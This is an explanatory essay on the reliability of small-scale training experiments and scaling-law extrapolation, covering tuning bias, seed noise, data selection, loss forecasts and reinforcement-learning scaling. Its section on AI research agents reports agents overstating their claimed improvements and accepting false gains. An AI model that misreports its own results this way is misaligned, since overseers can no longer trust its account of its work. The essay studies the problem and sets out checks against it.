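A fair comparison gives the old and new training recipes equal compute, because a change can lower the loss after a given number of training steps while making every step 20 percent slower. Developers who spent the same extra compute on the old recipe might do just as well.

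König and colleagues judge small machine learning experiments by four standards from the social sciences. Statistical validity means there are enough runs to rule out luck, and internal validity means the change itself caused the difference. Construct validity means the experiment measures what the researchers wanted to know. External validity means the answer also applies to the model they intend to build. Well-run small experiments can meet the first two standards, but they can't establish transfer, which is whether a result found at small scale still holds at large scale. Researchers have to train larger models to find that out.

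Construct validity, or whether an experiment measures what it is meant to measure, is easy to overlook. For example, researchers who study whether models leak private data often take a finished model and train it further on the sensitive text several times over. In its main training, a model usually sees each text once and forgets much of what it saw early on. The small experiment therefore tends to overstate the leak, and using more seeds does not correct this.

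### Why small runs cost so little

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so

C = 6 × p × d

where C is compute in FLOP, p is the number of parameters and d is the number of tokens. A larger model needs more data to make good use of its size. If developers double the data whenever they double the parameters, compute goes up fourfold, and in general it grows with the square of the model's size.

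*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. The largest model is about 8, 32 and 256 times the size of the others, and the numbers of runs are the squares of these ratios.

The 4-million-parameter models train in under an hour on a single chip. At $2 an hour, 256 such runs would cost at most about $500. Cost is therefore hardly a good reason for a programme that can afford a frontier model to try only a few settings on its small ones.

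### Tuning and the neglected baseline

Many researchers have concluded that models below about 100 million parameters are too erratic to learn from. Lourie and colleagues suspected that the researchers had tuned these models badly. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to the losses and checked it against models of up to 268 million. Then they varied how many combinations of hyperparameter settings they tried at each size.

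With 4 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Choices that researchers often argue about, such as which parameters to count, mattered much less than the number of configurations.

Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings suit them. Lourie and colleagues picked settings at random and measured what share came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit of loss) of the best achievable result. The share was 7.9 percent for a model with 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent for one with 134 million. At these rates, someone who tries four random settings has a 28 percent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. A 95 percent chance would take about 37 tries on the smaller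 model and nine or ten on the larger.

The paper also estimates γ, the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter, which falls towards one as models grow. After M random tries, the remaining error shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). Halving the error therefore takes about 1.4 times as many tries if one hyperparameter matters, and four times as many if four do.

A team can therefore easily make a new idea look better than it is by accident. Suppose a team invents a method that has no effect. It is excited about the new method, so it tries 64 configurations of it and only four of the old one. All 68 results come from the same distribution, so the new method has a 64/68, or 94 percent, chance of producing the best one. Repeating the best run of each method with fresh seeds may well confirm the result, because the new method probably does have better settings. The team would then credit its invention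 with a gain that came from tuning.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the old question of whether a transformer, the standard design for language models, should have its normalisation layers before or after the main computation in each block. These layers keep the model's internal numbers in a manageable range. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with 1,535 small runs, which by their rule for estimating compute used about as much as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters.

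They knew the answer when they started, so this was an easier test than an open question. But they tried about four times as many configurations of the losing design at the two smaller sizes, and an equal number at the largest, so neglecting the baseline cannot explain the result. One way of extending their curves favoured the losing design at sizes they had not tested, which is a problem of extrapolation.

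### Telling a gain from noise

Even with perfect tuning, a team can mistake luck for progress. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models three times each with different seeds and scored them on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. For some recipes, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks.

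If each version has n runs and a single run has standard deviation σ, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between their averages is

σ × √(2/n)

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 2.8 points with one run of each, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. With three runs of each, the standard error is 1.6 points. Reducing it to half a point would take 32 runs of each, and few teams will pay for that many at this size. Finding a better measure is usually cheaper.

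*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose a benchmark by comparing its signal with its noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of comparable models, divided by the average score. The noise is how much one model's score varies between its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. If models score between 30 and 40 percent and one model's score typically varies by half a point, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20. If they score between 34 and 36 percent with the same variation, the ratio is about 4, and the ranking is much less reliable.

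To test the idea, the researchers used small models to rank 25 sets of training data and checked how often the ranking of each pair held at 1 billion parameters. The rankings held more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted much. The correlation comes from a small suite of multiple-choice benchmarks, so the figure could easily change, but the principle is sensible.

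The noise measure is also practical because it needs no extra training. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with the data in different orders. The benchmarks that were noisy across these models were mostly the same ones that were noisy between checkpoints. A reviewer can therefore estimate roughly how much chance affects a result from the records of a single run.

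Averaging scores over several checkpoints and dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark reduced the noise. Another remedy is to measure the probability a model gives the correct answer instead of marking its answers right or wrong. A small model might raise that probability from 10 to 20 percent and still give a wrong answer a higher one, so its accuracy doesn't change even though it has improved. Magnusson and colleagues found that with such probabilities, they could pick the better data over 80 percent of the time on several benchmarks, including two programming tests, using experiments that took 0.01 percent of the large model's compute.

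### Choosing the training data

Loss is a good way to compare models trained on the same data. Models trained on different data can have equal loss but different abilities, so Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to research on model design. But developers also use small runs to choose data, which is one of their most important decisions.

The DataDecide study tested this directly. Magnusson and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each, though they stopped most of the repeat runs early to save money. They then measured how often the better of two datasets at a small size was also better at 1 billion parameters. Comparing models of 150 million parameters, which by the square rule use about 2 percent of the compute of the largest models, identified the better dataset in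 about 80 percent of pairs, against 50 percent for guessing.

The 25 datasets form 300 possible pairs, and a team relying on these models would misjudge which dataset is better in about 60 of them. In many of those pairs, the two datasets are probably so close that the wrong choice matters little. The results also varied a lot between benchmarks. Some gave reliable rankings with very small models, but BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost no help until the models were nearly full size. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes did no better for the same compute than comparing models at one size.

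Magnusson and colleagues set their hyperparameters by formula and used the same ones for every dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that in practice, after a data team recommends a dataset, another team tunes the large model to suit it. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original gave the better result at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one.

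Their explanation starts from a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on the test text is approximately

change = −η × a + ½η² × b

Here a measures how well the training data push the model in the direction that lowers the loss on the test text, and b measures the curvature of the loss along the way. The b term can be large enough to reverse a ranking at an ordinary learning rate, but it nearly vanishes at a tiny one because η² is far smaller than η, so the ranking then depends on a.

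Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. These models are poor, but they only have to rank the data. Across 23 data recipes and more than 20,000 training runs, they compared these rankings with those of larger models tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with low enough ones (1 would be perfect agreement). When a team relied on only its top few choices, standard rates could increase its loss by more than 0.25, which is a lot.

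The largest models in both studies had about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. DataDecide's 80 percent fairly summarises how well small runs do when nobody retunes anything, but it may be too high for a developer who does. Wang and colleagues' low learning rates look like an easy improvement, though their proof covers only a much simpler kind of model.

### Experiments run by AI agents

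In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that has an AI agent run experiments unattended. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, reads the loss and decides whether to keep the change. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes to the code of his nanochat project in 12 hours and lowered its loss without slowing training. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy thinks that any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate "can be autoresearched by an agent swarm".

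The five-minute limit makes the experiments comparable, whatever the agent changes. It also means the agent is looking for the best recipe for five minutes of training on that particular chip. A change that speeds up early learning would do well even if it did nothing for a longer run.

Research also involves more than improving one number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

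The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would, which one author called "a huge leap".

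An experiment that is too small to detect a real effect will usually show no effect, and a hasty researcher will then throw away a good idea. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is false positives. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents, which were honest about their results but bad at judging what the experiments could show. The agents gave up several attractive claims when the evidence went against them, including one headline result that did not hold up when the agent gave a rival method the same training budget.

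Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the failures are less likely to be due to a quirk of one model or its software. The researchers plan to try newer models.

Agents also overstate their successes. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared the improvements that agents claimed with the logs of 119 runs on tasks in language model training and chip design. Only 16 to 29 percent of the claimed improvements were real. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments but properly read and judged the results of only 30. The method can make mistakes because it relies on another AI model to pick out the claims, although software checks that model's quotations against the record. Even so, nobody should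 treat an agent's summary of its overnight work as a finding.

### More trials, more false positives

Suppose an agent tests 100 changes overnight, of which 5 help and 95 do nothing. The test detects 80 percent of real improvements and wrongly passes 5 percent of useless changes.

real improvements found = 5 × 0.80 = 4
useless changes passed = 95 × 0.05 = 4.75

More than half of the apparent discoveries are false, even though the test looks reasonable. If the agent repeats the test with fresh seeds on the changes that passed, about 3.2 real improvements and only 0.24 useless changes pass again. These few extra trials raise the share of real improvements on the list from less than half to 93 percent, but lose about one real improvement.

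If the agent tests 1,000 changes and good ideas are just as common as before, it finds ten times as many, and the same share of apparent improvements are real. But researchers tend to try their most promising ideas early. If the other 900 trials contain nothing useful, the agent ends up with 4 real improvements among about 54 apparent ones. After one round of repeats, more than 40 percent of those that pass are still false. More trials therefore produce more knowledge only while there are good ideas left to test, and the checks have to get stricter as the search gets longer.

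Many automated systems keep any change that scores better, which a useless change will do about half the time. *PACE* (2026) tested this rule on agents that modify themselves, a different task with the same statistical problem. The agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and an audit judged 72 to 100 percent of them false. Under proper statistical tests, they accepted fewer than one per run. Where the audit judged 72 percent false, more than a quarter of the accepted changes were real, so the stricter tests probably rejected some good ones too.

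False improvements do more harm when each experiment builds on the last. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that share one best version, and points out that replacing this version by mistake spoils every later comparison. The agents immediately accept a gain of more than two standard deviations. If the gain is smaller, they rerun the experiment with a second seed and accept the change if both runs beat the current best.

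That rule isn't very strict. If the current best's true score is known, about 26 percent of useless changes get through. A useless change has a 2.3 percent chance of clearing the two-deviation mark outright and a 47.7 percent chance of a smaller gain, which survives the second seed half the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the current best's recorded score is often partly luck, which makes it harder to beat. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter system, which first measures the noise between seeds and credits the best result only if reruns clear that noise by a set margin.

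Repeating an experiment with new random seeds does not help if the agent has adapted its ideas to one set of test questions. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, let agents search for better forecasting methods and then evaluated the results on data kept out of the search (Shin 2026). The agents found methods that beat the original study's benchmarks. Keeping data back is an old precaution, but it matters more when a machine can look at the same test hundreds of times.

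A good score may also be due to the program that implements an idea rather than to the idea itself. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several programs for the same idea, then compared the selected code with fresh versions. On 31 tasks of classifying data in tables, the selected code scored about 0.4 percentage points higher. The uncertainty was wide, and in one version of the analysis most of the difference came from a single task. Still, a manager who wants to know whether an idea works might learn more by asking a second team to implement it from scratch than by asking the first to rerun its code.

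### What an outsider should ask for

The most useful document is the full list of runs, including failures and runs stopped early. A team that reports 20 successes should be able to say whether they came from 25 attempts or 2,500. If the list contains hardly any failures, the team has probably left some out or tested only changes everybody knew would work.

A reviewer should also check that the team tuned the baseline as thoroughly as the new recipe and can show the full spread of results for both. A baseline taken from an old paper, or not retuned since the project began, is a bad sign. So is a benchmark that changes from one experiment to the next, since a team with 30 benchmarks can usually find one on which its idea wins.

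Sound experiments tend to produce some results that don't fully support the claim being tested. A gain might shrink between 34 million and 134 million parameters, or hold with four seeds and fail with the fifth. A team that reports these results and explains what it did about them is more believable than one whose charts all support its claim.

If a programme claims a long series of improvements, the reviewer can ask it to train the original and final recipes side by side, with equal tuning, new random seeds and test data that nobody has used. Ten gains of 0.01 in loss should add up to about 0.1. The total may be smaller even if each gain was real, because two changes can fix the same problem, but if it is close to zero, most of the gains were not real. At about $6,000 for a two-day trial on 64 chips, four runs of each recipe would cost about $48,000 before tuning. Ideally, someone outside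 the team would run them.

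## Extrapolating from small runs to a large one

Suppose a laboratory has tuned its small models properly, repeated its experiments and settled on a training recipe. Before spending several hundred million dollars on a single large run, it has to predict how well the resulting model will perform. The usual method is to fit a curve to the losses of the small models against their size and extend it to the size of the large one.

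The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, because a writer could reasonably choose any of several words next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on limited text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

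To fit the curve, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Each run gave one set of values for N, D and L. They then searched for the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) that brought the formula closest to the measured losses. They used an error measure that limits the influence of badly fitting runs, because otherwise the formula matched the small runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly. If a team has tried several hyperparameter settings at each size, it first has to pick the best run for each combination of N and D, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes.

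The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, anyone can estimate the loss of a model that nobody has trained. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 (after rounding)

For a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. The two runs need roughly the same compute, so the smaller model is the better use of it. These constants apply only to one company's data and training methods, so a different laboratory has to fit its own. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) notes that other researchers have disputed the exact values.

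If a laboratory always divides its compute between size and data in the best way, the formula simplifies to

L(C) = E + k × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) estimates γ at about 0.154, which means that ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss, the part above E, by about 30 percent. The paper also finds that nearly all studies that leave out E get an exponent of about 0.05.

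Leaving out E may cause little error within the range of the small runs, but a curve without it keeps falling towards zero. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted such a curve to small models' results on a word-prediction test and underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50, about eight times the 0.06 difference between the two models above. Adding E cut the average error from about 22 percent to 6 percent on one set of models and to 10 percent on another.

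### Two laws, two recommendations

Scaling laws became popular after *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper advised developers to train very large models on relatively modest amounts of data. For a tenfold increase in compute, it recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Many developers followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

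Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the calculation above, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. In a smaller trial at 10^21 FLOP, they trained two models, each close to the size recommended by one of the two laws, and the model based on their own law had the lower loss.

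Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mostly to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs looked worse than they should have and extra data looked less valuable.

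Later researchers found other causes. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces the conflict to how Kaplan and colleagues counted the compute in a model's last layer, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start of training and how they tuned models of different sizes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct and simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range. Like Kaplan, it did not count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a small model, but the share becomes tiny as models grow. The simulation gave a result close to Kaplan's, so two teams could recommend quite different models from the same underlying law.

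The mistake wasted a larger share of compute as models grew. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to Hoffmann's advice was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and 4 times for one the size of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. These figures come from comparing the two formulas, not from training the models again. If they are roughly right, a laboratory that followed the old advice at the largest scale wasted three quarters of its compute, and would have seen little sign of this in its small experiments.

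Even Hoffmann's paper doesn't give one clear answer for very large models. For a model with 400 million parameters, two of its methods give recommended totals of 7.7 billion and 9.2 billion training tokens. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, they give 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion. The researchers also noticed that their best results followed a slight curve, so very small models led to different predictions from larger ones. They left this for future work.

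### GPT-4 and what came after

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve, which included a term for irreducible loss, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any of its results. They measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. Judging from the report's chart, the prediction was highly accurate.

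This is good evidence that a skilled team can extrapolate a long way. But OpenAI gave no numerical error and did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation. They also don't know how many other forecasts OpenAI made, or how those turned out.

OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short programs. It took the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished. Most were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this. The engineers could only make predictions for problems that smaller models sometimes solved, which made the exercise easier.

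Researchers have since tested the standard formula on public data, with mixed results. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted curves to 221 of Hoffmann's runs, all on models with up to 4 billion parameters, and predicted 24 larger ones with an average error of about 1 percent. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) used Hoffmann's data for a harder test, leaving a 50-fold gap between the largest compute budget used for fitting and the largest they predicted. The formula matched the runs well when they fitted it to all of them, but its predictions across the gap were clearly worse, and the error grew as they widened the gap.

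A 1 percent error in loss also corresponds to a large difference in compute, because most of the loss is irreducible. Only about 0.25 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 lies above E, the irreducible part. One percent of 1.94 is about 0.02, and with Hoffmann's constants a developer would need about 1.7 times the compute to lower the loss by that much. A reviewer should therefore ask for the error as a multiple of compute.

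Li and Maddison suggest a more complicated formula that also accounts for batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each correction. Small batches make the corrections noisier, an effect the standard formula leaves out. Their formula predicted losses better than the standard one at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs it was fitted to. But their largest run used about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o.

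A formula that fits better doesn't necessarily extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. When fitted to one full set of runs, its error was about half that of Hoffmann's formula within the fitted range (0.41 against 0.77) but only slightly lower far outside it (2.32 against 2.46). The choice of runs can matter as much as the choice of formula. When the researchers fitted both laws to an L-shaped selection of the same runs, the new law's error far outside the fitted range was 1.57, against 9.82 for Hoffmann's.

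Researchers can also be too easily satisfied. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and tests it on models up to 20 times larger. It says that the law "transfers cleanly", but the typical error is about 8 percent of the loss. The law also covers repeated training on the same text, which is a harder problem. It may be accurate enough to show whether more data would help, but it is far from accurate enough to choose between two similar recipes.

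### How a small disagreement grows

The following numbers are invented, to illustrate how errors grow. Let C be compute relative to the smallest run, and suppose two analysts fit these curves to the same small models:

fit 1 = 1.7 + 1.0 × C^(−0.150)
fit 2 = 1.8 + 0.9 × C^(−0.170)

| Compute (C) | Fit 1 | Fit 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 2.408 | 2.408 | under 0.001 |
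| 100 | 2.201 | 2.211 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 2.055 | 2.078 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 1.951 | 1.988 | 0.037 |

Between C = 1 and C = 10 the curves are never more than 0.002 apart, a gap that small variations between random seeds could easily hide. The analysts disagree about both the irreducible loss and the exponent, but these differences cancel out in the range where they have data.

At C = 10,000 the gap is still only 0.037, but it represents a lot of money. If fit 1 is right, the laboratory could reach the loss that fit 2 predicts with about 4,000 units of compute, 2.5 times less. If fit 2 is right, the laboratory would need about 36,000 units, 3.6 times more, to reach the loss that fit 1 predicts, and a director who had budgeted $390 million based on fit 1 would need about $1.4 billion.

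Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They made several independent estimates of one scaling law, each from 128 runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied greatly. The accurate predictions described earlier were for models only about eight times the size of the largest ones fitted. The researchers warn that comparing two designs by extending their curves much further amounts to comparing two unreliable guesses at the irreducible loss.

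This explains the conflicting curves in their study of normalisation layers. The usual design was predicted to stay ahead at untested sizes when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both designs, but to fall behind when they let the irreducible losses differ. They resolved the conflict by relying on sizes close to their data, which is sensible for choosing a design but less useful for forecasting a run 10,000 times larger.

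More small runs would reduce this kind of error, especially at the smallest and largest sizes, where a mistake tilts the curve most. They would not help if something changed at large scale, as it did at the National Ignition Facility.

### Hyperparameters for a model nobody can tune

A forecast also assumes that the large run will be about as well tuned as the small ones, but developers can't try hundreds of settings on a model that takes months to train. OpenAI gives this as the main reason it worked on making GPT-4's training predictable.

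The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In a wider model, each unit adds up more inputs, so a training step of the same size changes its output more. The best learning rate therefore usually falls as a model gets wider, and one that suits a small model can make a large one unstable.

One solution is maximal update parametrization, or µP, which Greg Yang and his co-authors introduced in 2021. Engineers who use µP adjust each layer's starting values and learning rate to its width, so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount in a small model as in a large one. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the learning rate of the inner layers falls in proportion to their width. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, a model with a width of 4,096 would use

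0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625

Engineers can then tune the small model thoroughly and calculate the settings for the large one. Others measure the best learning rate at several model sizes, fit a curve to those values and extend it to the large model, much as they do with the loss.

The original method mainly deals with width. A large model usually also has more layers and is trained for longer with bigger batches, and each of these changes may need its own rule. Li and Maddison point out that it is often unclear how these rules interact. Lourie and colleagues, however, think many methods work reasonably well because larger models are less sensitive to their settings, though all the models they trained were small.

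Hyperparameter transfer makes a large run less likely to fail because of bad settings. It doesn't show what loss the run will reach, or whether a new idea that helped a small model will help a large one.

### Reinforcement learning

After the main training on text, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the methods that led to correct answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, say that OpenAI used over ten times as much compute on this stage for o3 as for o1.

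They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved. This can't exceed 100 percent, so they used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the model approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain. B determines how steep the curve is. (A and B have nothing to do with the constants in Hoffmann's formula.)

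In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000 hours. The results followed the prediction closely. The team did the same with a larger model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 hours and extending it to about 45,000.

These extrapolations cover a factor of two or three, compared with the factor of 10,000 that OpenAI claimed for GPT-4's loss. They also predict the later part of a run from its earlier part, with the same model and data. A manager could use them to decide whether to continue a run, but they are little help in predicting how a much larger model will do.

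Khatri and colleagues also found that methods with better results at small budgets could do worse at large ones, because they had lower ceilings. Calculating the last layer's outputs more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other popular techniques mostly helped the model approach the same ceiling sooner. A short comparison can therefore pick the wrong method, so the researchers estimated each method's ceiling separately from how fast it approached that ceiling.

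But a ceiling is hard to estimate before the results begin to level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reaching this point usually takes more compute than most researchers can afford. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, and both fit the observed results almost perfectly. Predictions for up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. The simpler curve would eventually pass 100 percent, so it must fail at some point, but a good fit to the early results doesn't show when.

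### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

People who pay for a model want it to write software, answer medical questions or solve engineering problems, and they rarely care about its loss. A laboratory can predict the loss perfectly and still not know whether the model will do any of these tasks.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or hardly changed.

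The data came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which proposed a law for average performance across tasks and left individual tasks to future work. Both papers can be right, because irregular results on single tasks partly cancel out in an average. The average is still of little use to a health ministry that needs a model to do one particular job.

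The figure of 39 percent also depends on how researchers run the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that three of the ten tasks that appeared in two studies behaved differently in each. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in the first study but improved steadily in the second. Scores on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models were too similar in loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

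Supporters of small experiments have a good reply, part of which was published before the 39 percent figure. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relationship between a model's training loss and its loss on other tests depends mainly on its training data. In their later work on small models, Lourie and colleagues conclude that models with the same training data and equal loss have similar abilities, whatever their size or design. On the few simple tasks they tested, models with two different designs followed the same trend.

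Comparing losses can show which of two designs is better, but not how capable the better one will be. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks, models begin to improve only once their loss falls below a certain level. If every small model's loss is above that level, they will all score at chance, and their scores can't be used to predict how a model below it will perform.

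The reply also fails when developers change the data, which they do constantly. Lourie, Hu and Cho give an example with two training datasets and a test of conversational question answering. One dataset looked better when they measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on code.

Some researchers have tried to get more information out of small models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful detail, and trains a neural network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), Koh, Suk and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was noisy and tended to fall with more training, while larger models steadily improved.

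They therefore had a much stronger model write out its reasoning for each problem and measured how well the small model could predict that text, instead of marking the small model's own answers. They gave more weight to tokens that the stronger model was confident about, because these tended to be in the steps that mattered. Across six benchmarks, this measure tracked the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters better than the alternatives, with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

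Most of those tests of the method were easier than a real forecast, because the researchers had already trained the large models and used some of their scores to work out the relationship before predicting the rest. In a more realistic test, they applied a relationship from one dataset to another, using a 1-billion-parameter model to predict a 7-billion-parameter one. This worked well, but their budget allowed them to try only one new dataset.

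### What a credible forecast contains

Only larger runs can confirm that findings from small runs hold at scale. König and colleagues describe both successful and failed extrapolations. One team accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute, but several others found that their scaling laws stopped working when the mix of training data changed.

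A programme can check much of its extrapolation before the final run by training models of intermediate size. In the invented example, suppose the full run at C = 10,000 costs $390 million. A run at C = 100 would cost about $3.9 million and one at C = 1,000 about $39 million. The two fits differ by 0.010 at the first size and 0.023 at the second, so careful runs could show which fit is more accurate. The two smaller runs would add 11 percent to the cost, which is a reasonable price for finding out that the main run needs 3.6 times its budget.

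The programme also has to write down its forecast before it sees the result. Marin, a project that builds language models in public, did this for a model with 25 billion parameters, according to *About Delphi*, a page by FriendliAI, which hosts the models. Marin based the forecast on 300 times less compute than the full run used, and the final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast. Marin also trained models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP that it kept out of the fit, and it used several random seeds. The full run used 10^23 FLOP, at least 100 times less than a frontier model, but outsiders can check far more of this forecast than they could of OpenAI's.

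Marin later preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a larger model with a different design. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the model achieved a lower loss. A lower loss is better, but the forecast was still off. A team could look successful by registering cautious forecasts and then beating them, so a reviewer should check how close the forecasts were, as well as how many were beaten.

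An error range makes a forecast easier to judge. Teams often calculate one by repeating the fit on random selections of their runs, but the resulting range can be too narrow. When Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their runs this way for their first method, the exponent for model size was between 0.488 and 0.502. Their third method gave 0.46, well outside that range. A realistic range has to include the results of other reasonable formulas and fitting methods, and it should widen as the forecast moves further from the data.

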